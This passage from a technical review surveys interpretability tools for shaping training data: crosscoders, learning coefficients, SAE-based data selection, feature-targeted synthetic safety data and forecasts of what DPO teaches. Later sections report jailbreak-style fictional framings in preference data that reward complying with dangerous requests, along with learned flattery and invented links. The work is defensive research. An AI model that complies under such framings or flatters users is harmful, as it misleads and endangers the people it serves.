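Crosscoders can show when a concept forms, but not why one model learns it and another doesn't. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, propose that concepts compete for space, and that rare ones lose in small models. In their simplified theory, a model with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest utility:

$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k \lambda_{k,j}$$

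Here $\pi_k$ is how often task $k$ occurs and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the task's $j$-th feature reduces its error. Suppose a common task makes up 90% of the data and has three features, which reduce its error by 4, 2 and 1. A rare task makes up the other 10% and has one feature, which reduces its error by 5. The utilities are 3.6, 1.8 and 0.9 for the common task and 0.5 for the rare one, so a model with room for three features never learns the rare task.

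A fourth slot would solve the problem, and so would more data for the rare task. If the rare task's share of the data rises to 20%, its utility becomes 1.0, while the utility of the common task's weakest feature falls to 0.8. The model with three slots then learns the rare task instead of that feature. A developer who changes the data mixture for a small model should therefore check what the model stops learning.

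The theory also predicts how the rare skill gets lost. Each rare example moves the weights a little towards the skill. A small model still makes errors on the common tasks, and the updates that correct them undo this progress before the next rare example arrives. A large enough model has already learned the common tasks well, so updates from those tasks are weak and progress on the rare skill accumulates.

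To test this on language models, the researchers mixed two artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. One task was to learn a hidden ordering of 100 tokens from comparisons of two at a time. The other was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The researchers varied how often the tasks appeared, from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks from much rarer examples than smaller models could. They also did better on examples held back for testing, so they had not just memorised the training examples.

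The models also learned the comparison task less well when the same number of examples came in bursts with long gaps between them. In the model with 20 million parameters, gradients from ordinary text often pointed along the direction that mattered for this task and varied widely from batch to batch. In the model with a billion parameters, those gradients were almost unrelated to that direction. This is good evidence for interference, though it comes from a single task and a selection of neurons in the first layer.

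### A measure of change without labels

The local learning coefficient (LLC) offers another way to find the moments when a model changes. It measures how many nearby settings of the weights would work almost as well as the current ones. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the current loss. For small $\epsilon$, and leaving out a possible logarithmic factor,

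$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

and the exponent $\lambda$ (unrelated to the penalty weight above) is the LLC. With one weight $w$ and a loss of $w^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ lie between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss is $w^4$, the valley is flatter and $\lambda$ is 1/4. For a real network, researchers estimate the LLC by sampling weights close to the current ones and measuring how much worse they do on average.

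*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides a language model's training into five stages at the plateaus of the LLC. The researchers could not tell from the LLC what the model learned in each stage, so they used other tests. They linked the first stage to common pairs of tokens, the second to longer sequences, and the third and fourth to the two parts of the mechanism for continuing repeated sequences. They found no significant change in the fifth. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), used a related measure called susceptibility, calculated for individual tokens, but still listed the main developments of the fifth stage as undetermined.

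The LLC covers the whole network and doesn't depend on a dictionary, so it could reveal a change in a layer nobody had thought to read. It might work well for choosing checkpoints before training a crosscoder, in place of the accuracy and similarity curves that Bayazit and colleagues used.

### How a dictionary goes out of date

A developer who labels an SAE's features early in training will want to keep using the labels. But the model's direction for a concept can change with further training, while the SAE still detects the old direction. If the direction turns by 60 degrees, the SAE picks up the concept at half strength, which may be too weak to activate the feature. Another concept's direction may also turn towards the old one and activate the feature, so the label would be wrong.

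Ge and colleagues found that most features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to their directions after it, so a dictionary made before that step would be almost useless later. The directions then turned more slowly, and at the end of training they still resembled those from just after the change. A dictionary made in the middle of training should therefore stay useful for longer, but probably not until the end.

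Stecher and colleagues examined what a feature responds to separately from the direction it writes in, using about 50 long-lasting features in each of their two models. By step 1,000, these features already responded to much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions would still change a lot. Putting the step-1,000 directions into the final SAEs raised the loss by 0.96 in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger, which was more than the increases of 0.90 and 0.52 from removing the features altogether.

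These figures are rough because the main SAEs were each trained on only 256,000 activations, far fewer than the millions that Koriagin and colleagues found a good dictionary needs. The study also left out any feature that fired on fewer than one token in 200, so its results don't cover how rare concepts change during pre-training.

A developer can do a simple check on an ageing dictionary by measuring its reconstruction error on each new checkpoint. Because this error is an average, it can stay low even when a rare feature is lost. The developer should therefore also keep a fixed set of labelled texts, including near misses, for every feature that a decision depends on, and test the feature on them at each checkpoint. If the feature starts to fail, the developer should train a new linear probe on the same texts at the new checkpoint. If the probe succeeds, the model still represents the concept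 and the dictionary needs replacing. If the probe also fails, the model may have lost the concept or begun to represent it in another form.

A crosscoder can measure how far each direction has turned, but only between checkpoints it was trained on. Adding a checkpoint requires another training run or a larger crosscoder. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training on one GPU takes about 6 hours for two checkpoints of a billion-parameter model and 12 hours for three. Ge and colleagues note that the memory and computation required grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints.

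### Whether it has guided the choice of data

None of these studies used its readings to choose the data for a real pre-training run. The crosscoder studies examined public models that others had already trained. They described which concepts formed and when, but did not test whether different data would have changed the results.

Huang and colleagues came closest, because they varied the frequency and spacing of examples and measured the effect. They suggest that adding examples of a skill may be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. But their tasks were artificial, and they chose the amounts in advance instead of adjusting them based on what they read from the model. A developer could next look for a rare skill whose feature repeatedly appears and fades, then train one copy of the model with extra examples of that skill and another without them.

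Such a comparison would need to run long enough for early differences in readout speed to stop mattering much. He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast the readout learned. Early on, the model with the fastest readout had a loss 1.20 lower than the standard model's, but by the end all the models' losses were within 0.06 of each other. A data mixture that sped up the readout could likewise look better in a short trial. The researchers suggest ranking training recipes with probes instead, but have not yet tested whether those rankings would match the final results.

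## Selecting and generating fine-tuning data by the features it activates

Testing whether feature readings can improve training data takes less compute in fine-tuning than in pre-training. A run on a few thousand examples takes hours, so a developer can train one model on data chosen by the features it activates and another on data chosen at random, then compare them. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. An SAE gives a list of feature strengths for every token, so they all first had to turn these lists into one list for each example.

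Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, score a text on each feature by the feature's highest strength on any token. If a "ferry" feature has strengths of 0, 3.1 and 0.4 on three tokens, the text's score is 3.1. This score tends to be higher for longer texts, because they have more tokens on which a feature might fire. Other groups use the strengths on a single token, usually the last one, because attention lets it draw on everything before it. However, the last token may be a full stop that carries little information about the text's subject.

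### Surveying a dataset before choosing from it

Jiang and colleagues ran texts through Llama 3.3 70B, which served as a separate "reader" model, and a Goodfire SAE with 65,536 features. To compare two datasets, they subtracted the share of documents in which each feature fires in one dataset from its share in the other. In tests with known differences, GPT-5 scored each of the top five features 1 for a match, 0.5 for something related and 0 for a miss. The average score was 0.75 for film genres and 0.8 for tones of voice. The usual alternative, in which a language model reads pairs of documents and proposes differences, cost two to eight times as much and found smaller differences on average.

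The same readings can reveal concepts that occur together more often than they should. For features $i$ and $j$, let $p_i$ and $p_j$ be the shares of documents in which each fires and $p_{ij}$ the share in which both do. The normalised pointwise mutual information is

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\ln\big(p_{ij} / (p_i\,p_j)\big)}{-\ln p_{ij}}$$

Normalized pointwise mutual information is 0 for two features that fire independently and 1 for two that always fire together. If two features each fire in 50 of 1,000 documents and coincide in 10, it is 0.3. The researchers kept pairs with high values and unrelated labels, which excludes pairs like "dog" and "pet". As a test, they hid ten texts with artificial patterns, such as Croatian full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The features revealed the patterns. A language model that read the whole collection found them only when the texts were in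 certain orders.

They also searched the post-training data of Tulu-3, an open model, and found that maths prompts in one format were paired with the phrase "I hope it is correct". The trained model had learned to add the phrase whenever a prompt had that format. This behaviour is harmless, and the researchers found it after training, but a developer who ran the same search before training could have prevented it.

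A dictionary of this size has about two billion pairs of features, so someone still has to read the top of the list and judge which pairs matter. This dictionary is also a poor choice for surveying safety data. Only 61,521 of its features have labels, possibly because Goodfire removed many of the harmful ones.

### Sorting texts with a handful of features

A developer who wants to remove toxic texts needs a yes-or-no answer for each one. *Qwen-Scope* describes a classifier made only of SAE features. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and gave every feature the score

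$$\Delta_f = P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(f \text{ fires} \mid \text{clean})$$

The researchers kept up to ten features with the highest scores and classified a new text as toxic if any of them fired on any token. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that are toxic with the share of toxic texts that are flagged. For English, F1 exceeded 0.90 in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. These scores are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that performed best on the test texts. However, the layer with the largest single $\Delta_f$ was usually the best or close to it, so a developer can choose a layer without using the test texts.

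Features found in English also worked well for Russian and French, less well for Arabic and Chinese, and worst for Amharic. The larger model did better across languages. When the team searched for features in each language separately, the top features overlapped most between European languages and in the middle layers. A developer who filters a multilingual dataset with English features would therefore leave more toxic text in the languages furthest from English. An F1 score averaged across languages would not show this, so the developer would need labelled texts in each language to measure how much is left.

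The team argues for features over a trained classifier because a tenth of the labelled texts gave 99% of the performance. But a linear probe can also learn from a few hundred examples, and the team doesn't compare the two. Half of the test texts were toxic, so the score understates how much false alarms would matter in a dataset where toxic texts are rare. A rule that flags a text when any one of several features fires also combines their false alarms. Ten features that each fire on 1% of clean texts could together flag almost 10% of them.

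### Covering as many features as possible

Removing bad examples still leaves the question of which good ones to keep. One answer is to keep a varied set. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder*, measured variety by the number of different features a set activates. They worked at Meta and trained their own SAE, with 131,072 features, on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their greedy method sorts the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest and goes down the list. If $C$ is the set of features covered so far and $T_q$ the set that example $q$ activates, it keeps $q$ when

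$$|C \cup T_q| > |C|$$

that is, when $q$ adds at least one new feature. If it reaches the end of the list before it has enough examples, it empties $C$ and goes through the rest again. A feature counts as active only above a strength of 10, since almost any long text activates a great many features weakly.

A second version, meant for larger sets, keeps an example if its overlap with $C$ is below 0.8. The published pseudocode divides the overlap by the size of $C$, so the fraction shrinks as $C$ grows and nearly every example would pass. Dividing by the size of $T_q$ would make more sense, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

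The main test was IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword three times. A Llama-2-13B model trained on the greedy selection of 3,000 of the 70,000 examples in the WizardLM dataset followed 34.8% of prompts under the strict rules. Training on the best rival selection gave 30.9%, and training on the whole dataset gave 35.5%. On AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers, the greedy selection also did far better than its rivals, even after a correction for length (22.8% against at most 9.6%).

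The results on the Alpaca dataset are less clear. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the length of a text and the number of features it activates, so a method that looks for new features will tend to pick long texts. The greedy method also starts with the longest instructions. With 1,000 examples it scored 26.8%, compared with 18.3% for a baseline that only takes the longest instructions. The baseline was slightly ahead with 3,000 examples (30.3% to 29.8%) and with 5,000 (27.4% to 27.0%). No selection came near the 36.2% from all 52,000 examples.

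Some of these gaps may be noise. The paper reports the greedy method on 1,000 Alpaca examples twice, at 26.8% in one table and 24.2% in another. The model also trained for 15 passes over the sets of 1,000 and 3,000 examples but only five over the set of 5,000, which may be why some scores fell as the data grew. The IFEval comparison has no randomly selected baseline.

### Choosing examples that activate a useful feature

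A varied set of examples suits general instruction-following, but a developer who wants to improve a model's mathematics may prefer examples that activate the features the model uses for mathematics. *From Insight to Action* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step version of this approach called Interpretability-Guided Data Selection.

The first step is to run the model on a small set of task examples, checking activations at one token per example, and keep as candidates the features that are active in at least 80% of the examples. For Gemma-2-2B and mathematics, this left about 0.09% of the features, or several hundred.

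Many of these features would be active on any text, so the next step tests each one by amplifying it. The method adds the feature's contribution to the activation a second time, $x' = x + a_f d_f$, and compares the scores $P$ on $M$ validation examples:

$$\Delta(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big[P_{\text{amplified}}(x_i) - P_{\text{original}}(x_i)\big]$$

The features with the largest gains form the set $F$, which had one member in the main experiments. In Gemma-2-2B, amplifying that feature raised mathematics accuracy by 12 points.

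Finally, the method scores each example in the pool by the summed strength of these features at the chosen token $t^*$ and keeps the top half:

$$S(x) = \sum_{f \in F} a_f(x, t^*)$$

Shi and colleagues found the features in instruction-tuned models and then fine-tuned the base models. For mathematics, they used one dataset to find features, selected fine-tuning data from 93,700 examples in a second dataset, and tested the models on 500 problems from a third. The table shows the share of problems that a model solved in at least one of eight attempts.

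| Model | All data | Random half | Best rival half | Half chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 32.2 | 29.2 | 30.0 | 37.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 40.8 | 37.2 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.8 | 58.7 | 60.5 | 61.1 |

The paper's headline result is a 17.4% relative gain over the full dataset for Gemma, which amounts to 5.6 points. For Qwen3-8B the gain is 0.3 points, or one to two problems out of 500. A score on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, and the paper reports a single figure for each setting, so the gains for Llama and Qwen over the full data could easily be chance. But the method beat the full data in all nine combinations of model and task, including summarisation and translation. Its advantage over a random half of the data is larger, between 2.4 and 8.6 points in the table. Half of this data, chosen this way, seems to do about as well as all of it.

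The feature's meaning is less certain. Amplifying it made Gemma write words like "answer" and "final" more often. The base model solved only 11.2% of the problems, and some of the gain after training may come from learning to present a final answer in the required form. Grading the solutions without regard to format would show how much of the gain comes from this.

The ablations also cast doubt on the amplification test. Gemma scored 37.2 when the researchers used the three best features instead of one, but only 31.8 with the five best, which is below the result for the full data. Using all the candidates, without the amplification test, gave 33.0. If the test identified the features that matter, its five best should have beaten several hundred untested ones. The top feature did recur when the researchers repeated the search with two other maths datasets, so it isn't specific to one source.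 But the method works with one feature and fails with five, so the developer has to tune the number carefully by training models.

The score also depends only on the question, not the answer, because $t^*$ is the colon just before the answer and a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. An example would therefore get the same score whether its solution was correct or wrong, so a developer with data of mixed quality needs to check the answers separately.

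Selecting the maths data with Llama took 2.5 hours, slightly less than scoring every example by its loss. But no SAE for Qwen3-8B was public at the time, and training one took about seven days on an H100 GPU for each of seven layers. That is almost certainly more computation than cutting a fine-tuning run in half would save, so the method is worthwhile when someone has already released an SAE for the model.

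### Ranking features without a task

Many fine-tuning sets have no single task to test features against. Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, rank features by how prominent they are in the dataset itself:

$$I_j = \frac{\mu_j\,\lVert d_j \rVert}{H_j}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the feature's average strength over the whole dataset, $\lVert d_j \rVert$ is the length of its direction (1 in most SAEs), and $H_j$ is the entropy of its strengths when it is active, which is low when those strengths are similar. The formula therefore favours features that activate often and strongly, with similar strength each time.

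The entropy term depends on the scale of the activations, so rankings from two SAEs with different scaling are hard to compare. For example, a feature with an average strength of 2 and an entropy of 1 scores 2, and ranks above one with an average strength of 6 and an entropy of 4, which scores 1.5. Multiplying all strengths by ten raises every entropy by $\ln 10$, about 2.3. The scores become 6.1 and 9.5, which reverses the order.

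The method takes the top five features, replaces the fifth with a random one for variety, and averages their strengths at each example's last token. It keeps the 100 highest-scoring examples. Swift and Psounis computed the features with Gemma 3 12B and one of the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, then trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and Qwen3 8B on Alpaca. They compared their method with GRAPE, which favors answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and S2L, which uses how a small model's loss on each example changes during training. AlpacaEval here is the win rate on 300 prompts, and Leaderboard is an average over six standard benchmarks.

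| Training data | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Leaderboard | Qwen: AlpacaEval | Qwen: Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |
| 100 at random | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |

On AlpacaEval, the feature method ranked first of the three selection methods for Llama and last for Qwen, but the differences are small. Llama's win rate of 0.95% is about three prompts out of 300, and the advantage over random selection for Qwen is five prompts. The paper combines the two tests with a harmonic mean. For Llama, this is roughly twice the AlpacaEval figure, so the combined score also depends on about three prompts. Each average covers three training runs, which makes the results slightly more reliable.

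The method lost its advantage as the amount of data grew. In trials with a 3-billion-parameter model, it beat random selection with 100 examples, tied with it at 1,000 and did worse at 10,000. Swift and Psounis suspect that randomly replacing features does more harm in larger sets, where they used up to 200 features and replaced a fifth of them.

UltraChat and Alpaca had the same top ten features, and the rankings of all 65,536 features had a correlation of 0.91. The researchers suggest that some features may be common to instruction-following data in general, but the labels of the top four suggest that these features may be common to English text in general. One has no label, and the others are "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers". Three of the four had no example texts to check a label against, and the examples for "numbers after quotes" only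 partly fitted it. Still, features for punctuation and numbers would be prominent in almost any English text. The formula doesn't compare the dataset with other text, so it can't separate features typical of instructions from those typical of English. If the top features are the same in every dataset, they don't describe a particular one, and the examples that activate them most strongly may not represent it either.

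Dividing each feature's importance by its importance in ordinary web text would test this. If the same features still ranked highest, the researchers' explanation would be much more plausible. The list of features also seems to have mattered little. In one of the trials with 100 examples, selecting examples by one feature and by five gave identical scores on AlpacaEval and all six benchmarks, so both probably chose nearly the same examples, with a single feature determining the result.

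### Writing examples for features the data never activates

All these methods choose from existing data, and the data may contain nothing suitable. Safety training has this problem because there are so many ways to ask for something harmful, most of them rare. *Qwen-Scope* describes a way to find the gaps and fill them:

1. Run a sample of the existing safety data through the model and SAE, and record which features fire at least once.
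2. Have a language model read every feature's label and score its relevance to safety training. Features above a threshold form the target set $T$.
3. For each target that never fired, have a language model write a plain request based on the label, then variants disguised as jailbreaks.
4. Write a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful answer if it isn't.
5. Run the new request through the model and keep the example only if the target feature fires.

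The measure of progress is feature coverage, the share of the target features that dataset $D$ activates at least once:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(D) = \frac{|\{f \in T : f \text{ fires on some example in } D\}|}{|T|}$$

The team applied this to Qwen3-8B, using an SAE at layer 30 and a public dataset of harmful and harmless prompts called WildJailbreak. The new examples covered 99.74% of the target features. The same number of examples from WildJailbreak, or of safety examples written without targets, left substantial gaps. This result is close to guaranteed, because the procedure writes examples for each missing feature and discards those on which it doesn't fire. Coverage also treats a feature that fires once, weakly, like one that fires in a thousand examples, and like any count of features it depends on the dictionary. The team itself says that coverage doesn't guarantee better behaviour. (It applies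 the same measure to benchmarks, to see which ones overlap.)

The data is best judged by how a model behaves after training on it. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus different safety sets, then measured how often harmful requests succeeded and how often the model refused harmless ones. The results are self-reported.

| Safety data added | Attacks that succeed (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Safety accuracy (%) |
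|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 3.5 | 61.75 |
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without targets | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic for missing features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |

Safety accuracy is 100 minus the average of the two error rates. It was 77.75 with the feature-driven data and 72.00 with the synthetic data generated without targets. The whole gain came from wrong refusals, which fell by 15.5 percentage points, while successful attacks rose from 20.0% to 24.0%. A developer who considers a successful attack more than about four times as bad as a wrong refusal ($15.5 / 4 \approx 3.9$) should therefore prefer the synthetic data generated without targets.

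The scores all move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts of each kind. With so few prompts, the 4-point difference in attacks could well be chance, but the 15.5-point difference in refusals is hard to explain that way. So the model probably became better at recognising harmless requests but no better at refusing harmful ones, which a developer might not expect from a method for finding missing safety features. With 8,000 examples, it also came within a point of the accuracy achieved with 120,000 real ones. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, it scored 77.0, compared with 82.6 for the model trained on 120,000 examples and 79.0 for the one without safety data.

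This experiment doesn't show that the SAE was necessary. The feature labels are a long and varied list of safety topics, and the synthetic data without targets was generated without such a list. A language model might have written a similar list and produced similar data. The activation check in the last step may also help, or it may only discard good examples for which the label was slightly wrong. The team got similar results when they repeated the synthesis with another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, so the improvement doesn't depend on which of the two models wrote the text. But this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the list and how much from the check.

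### Controls for a developer's own data

The first baseline for data selected by features is a random selection with the same number of examples and training steps. Comparing with the full dataset isn't enough, because a smaller set also means fewer updates, which can help or hurt the model regardless of which examples are chosen. Both methods need several runs with different random seeds, because a one-point gain from the features means little if three random selections differ by two points.

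Methods that count features or take their highest values need a separate control for text length. A developer can group the chosen examples by length and draw random examples from the same length ranges. Swift and Psounis limited every text to 256 tokens, which is simpler but cuts off long answers.

Researchers can test whether a particular feature matters by selecting data with other features that fire about as often but are unrelated to the task. Shi and colleagues did something close to this when they replaced their frequent features with random ones. Gemma's maths score fell to 29.2, the same as with a random half of the data. This is some of the best evidence in their paper that the choice of feature affects the result. The same test would be especially informative for features about quotation marks.

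Simpler methods detect known concepts better than SAE features do, so selecting data without an SAE is also worth trying. A language model could rate how well each example suits the task, or examples could be scored along the difference between the mean activations of task examples and ordinary text. Among the studies here, only Yang and colleagues compared their approach with one that uses raw activations, which skips examples too similar to those already chosen. Their greedy SAE method beat it by 5 points with 1,000 Alpaca examples but lost by a fraction of a point with 5,000.

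For synthetic data, the missing comparison requires two more training runs, one on examples written from the same feature labels without the activation check and one on examples written from a list of topics generated by a language model. If all three sets train equally good models, the developer can use the topic list without the SAE.

Finally, someone should read fifty of the chosen examples next to fifty rejected ones before training. This takes an hour and would probably reveal whether the selection depends on an irrelevant detail, such as apostrophes.

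## Predicting what a dataset will teach before training on it

A developer can read every example in a dataset and still be wrong about what a model will learn from it. Some unintended lessons are easy to spot, like the pirate speech in McGrath's arithmetic text. To predict the others, researchers run the examples through the model before training and study its activations.

### Taking one update apart

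McGrath's feature scores do this for a single training step. Each score is the feature's strength multiplied by the inner product of its direction and the gradient. In an example with invented numbers, activations have two coordinates and the text has three tokens. The gradients, with signs flipped so they point toward lower loss, are $(0.5, 0)$, $(0.1, 0.6)$ and $(0.4, -0.1)$.

| Feature | Direction | Strength at each token | Score |
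|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate speech | (1, 0) | 2, 1, 3 | (1.0 + 0.1 + 1.2) / 3 = 0.77 |
| Arithmetic | (0, 1) | 0, 4, 0 | 2.4 / 3 = 0.80 |
| Encouraging language | (0.6, 0.8) | 1, 0, 1 | (0.30 + 0.16) / 3 = 0.15 |
| Sea shanties | (0.8, 0.6) | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

This text pushes the model about as strongly towards pirate speech as towards arithmetic, and slightly towards an unrequested encouraging tone.

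The last row shows that the method can miss a concept that the model doesn't yet use on such texts but would learn to use. The direction for sea shanties agrees with the gradient at every token, so the model could lower its loss by turning that feature on. But the feature is off throughout, so its score is zero.

The score also describes activations, but training changes weights, and a change in the weights can affect the model's answers to every other text. McGrath himself calls the method "somewhat hacky" and says the field needs much better ways to interpret gradients.

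### Comparing preferred and rejected answers

Preference data are easier to forecast from because each pair contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one. If a concept is more common in the preferred answers, DPO should make it more common in the model's answers. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Anatomy of Post-Training* on Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 pairs used to train the OLMo models. The results are self-reported by Goodfire, which is building the method into Silico, the platform it sells.

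Their main procedure has six steps:

1. Run both answers of every pair through the model as it stands before DPO, and use an SAE with about 65,000 features to record the share of tokens on which each feature fires.
2. Group features that tend to fire together. This gave 814 clusters, which are less narrow than single features.
3. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer was preferred. This gave 512 groups with a median of 401 pairs.
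4. In each pair, give a feature +1 if it fires on more than 1% of the tokens in the preferred answer only, −1 if it does so in the rejected answer only, and 0 otherwise. Average these values over each feature cluster.
5. For every combination of a feature cluster and a group of pairs, subtract the average outside the group from the average inside it.
6. Discard combinations whose sign differs between two halves of the data, and rank the rest.

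In symbols, if feature $f$ fires on a share $c_f$ of the tokens in the preferred answer and $r_f$ in the rejected one, the score of pair $i$ on cluster $R$ and the effect for group $B$ are

$$u_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{f \in R}\big(\mathbf{1}[c_f > 0.01] - \mathbf{1}[r_f > 0.01]\big), \qquad \Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside } B} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside } B}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a cluster has ten features related to refusing. In one pair, six of them pass the threshold only in the rejected answer and one passes only in the preferred answer, so the pair scores −0.5. If the average score is −0.30 in a group of pairs about weapons and 0.05 in the other pairs, the effect is −0.35. The forecast is that training on these pairs will make the model refuse requests about weapons less often.

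The third step doesn't use the preferences, so that the test isn't circular. If the researchers had grouped pairs by the difference between the two answers, every group would show a difference. The subtraction in the fifth step removes effects common to the whole dataset. For instance, if preferred answers are longer, many features will appear to be linked to preference.

A second version of the procedure first finds the pairs whose prompts most strongly express a given cluster of features, then measures how the preferred answers differ from the rejected ones. This can distinguish a dataset that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests from one that also teaches it to refuse ordinary requests for advice.

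### What the R² of 0.9 measures

To check the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolci with DPO. They had the model answer Dolci's prompts before and after training, and measured how much each feature cluster changed. The main procedure's forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation in these changes between clusters ($R^2$ = 0.9), while forecasts from the version that starts from prompts accounted for 58% ($R^2$ = 0.58). Many of that version's prompt clusters cover only about 0.1% of the data, so they may have little effect on the trained model.

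The first result is strong, but the 90% figure is for changes in feature clusters, not behaviours, and it comes from one model and one dataset, on prompts from the training set. The method uses the SAE to measure both the forecast and the outcome, so a change that the SAE can't represent is missing from both.

Simpler methods might also do well on this test. DPO is meant to move a model from the rejected answers towards the preferred ones, so counting the bold text in each would probably be enough to predict that the model will use more of it. Goodfire's method measures the model before training, so what the model will learn is still an inference. The company's announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says instead that the method measures this directly, while a language model reading the dataset has to guess. It reports no test of a language model on the same forecasts.

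### The faults it found, and how far new data fixed them

The most serious fault in Dolci was that some pairs reward complying with dangerous requests. The announcement describes prompts that set up a fictional world without ethics and then ask for help buying an illegal substance. In these pairs, the preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses. Users of the tool can find such pairs by opening a highly ranked combination and reading its examples.

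SAE features helped find the fault, but Bhalla and colleagues repaired it with a simple difference of means. They used the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless prompts as a refusal direction, and scored each answer by its highest projection on that direction at any token. Then they removed the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer scored much higher for refusal than the preferred one. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on a set of safety tests, including results on Tulu 3, another model with its own preference data.

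| Model | Before DPO (%) | After DPO (%) | DPO without 5% of pairs (%) | DPO with reward shaping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

Removing the pairs undid the damage in all four models and kept most or all of DPO's gain in accuracy on other benchmarks. The figures for the two smaller models are the best of several settings, so they slightly overstate the benefit, but the two larger models had only one setting each. The table doesn't include results for removing a random 5% of pairs, but that alone is unlikely to cut harmful answers by a quarter or more in every model.

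Reward shaping keeps all the data and changes the DPO loss to

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\Delta_\pi + \lambda(s^+ - s^-)\big)$$

where $\Delta_\pi$ is the gap that DPO widens, and $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the standardised refusal scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Suppose $\lambda = -2$ and training is just starting, so $\Delta_\pi = 0$. In a pair where the rejected answer refuses and $s^+ - s^- = -1.5$, the added term is 3. This cuts the pair's pull on the model from 0.5 to 0.05. If the preferred answer refuses instead, the term is −3 and the pull rises to 0.95.

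Reward shaping can therefore make a model refuse more than the data alone would teach it to, which filtering can't do. It also made the models refuse harmless requests more often. Llama answered 88.8% of these before DPO, 98.8% after ordinary DPO, 96.0% with the filtered data and 84.4% with reward shaping.

Narrower faults were much harder to repair. The prompt-based version found four of them, and DPO made all four worse in Llama-3.1-8B.

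| Behaviour on 100 test prompts | Before DPO | After DPO | Best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented web links | 37 | 412 | 354 |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions (1 to 7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 |
| Naming a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 23% |
| Tropes from a genre of crude fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. It came from removing every pair with a web address in the preferred answer (3.75% of the data), which requires only a text search, not activations. Removing the clusters of pairs the tool had found for naming benchmarks and for the fan fiction left the scores slightly higher than after ordinary DPO.

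The fan fiction is one case where a forecast found the right examples but did not lead to a repair. Bhalla and colleagues later found a larger cluster of the same stories in the supervised fine-tuning data, so the model had already learned the genre before DPO. Other fiction in the preference data might then have reinforced what the model had learned.

They also planted faults of their own. In one case, they rewrote about 5% of the examples so that the answers kept mentioning goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half its answers to benchmark questions, and several interventions greatly reduced this. They built a direction for each planted trait from separate examples of that trait, so the experiment mainly tests whether a developer can remove a fault they can already name, though Goodfire presents the result as validation of the whole method.

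In a separate test, the team tried to stop Llama from learning individual formatting habits, such as using bold text or emojis. Most methods also reduced habits other than the target. Interventions based on SAE features had smaller side effects but removed less of the target habit, perhaps because the SAE splits "bold" into several features and the team used only one.

### Persona vectors

A developer who is worried about a particular trait, such as flattery, can use a persona vector instead of a dictionary. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure uses the description to produce one group of examples that show the trait and a contrasting group. The persona vector $v$ is the difference of means between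 the two groups. A developer can use it to monitor the trait or, by steering, to suppress it.

To forecast the effect of a training example, Chen and colleagues compare its answer $y$ with the answer $y'$ that the model already gives to the same prompt $x$. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write this projection difference as

$$P = v \cdot \big[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big]$$

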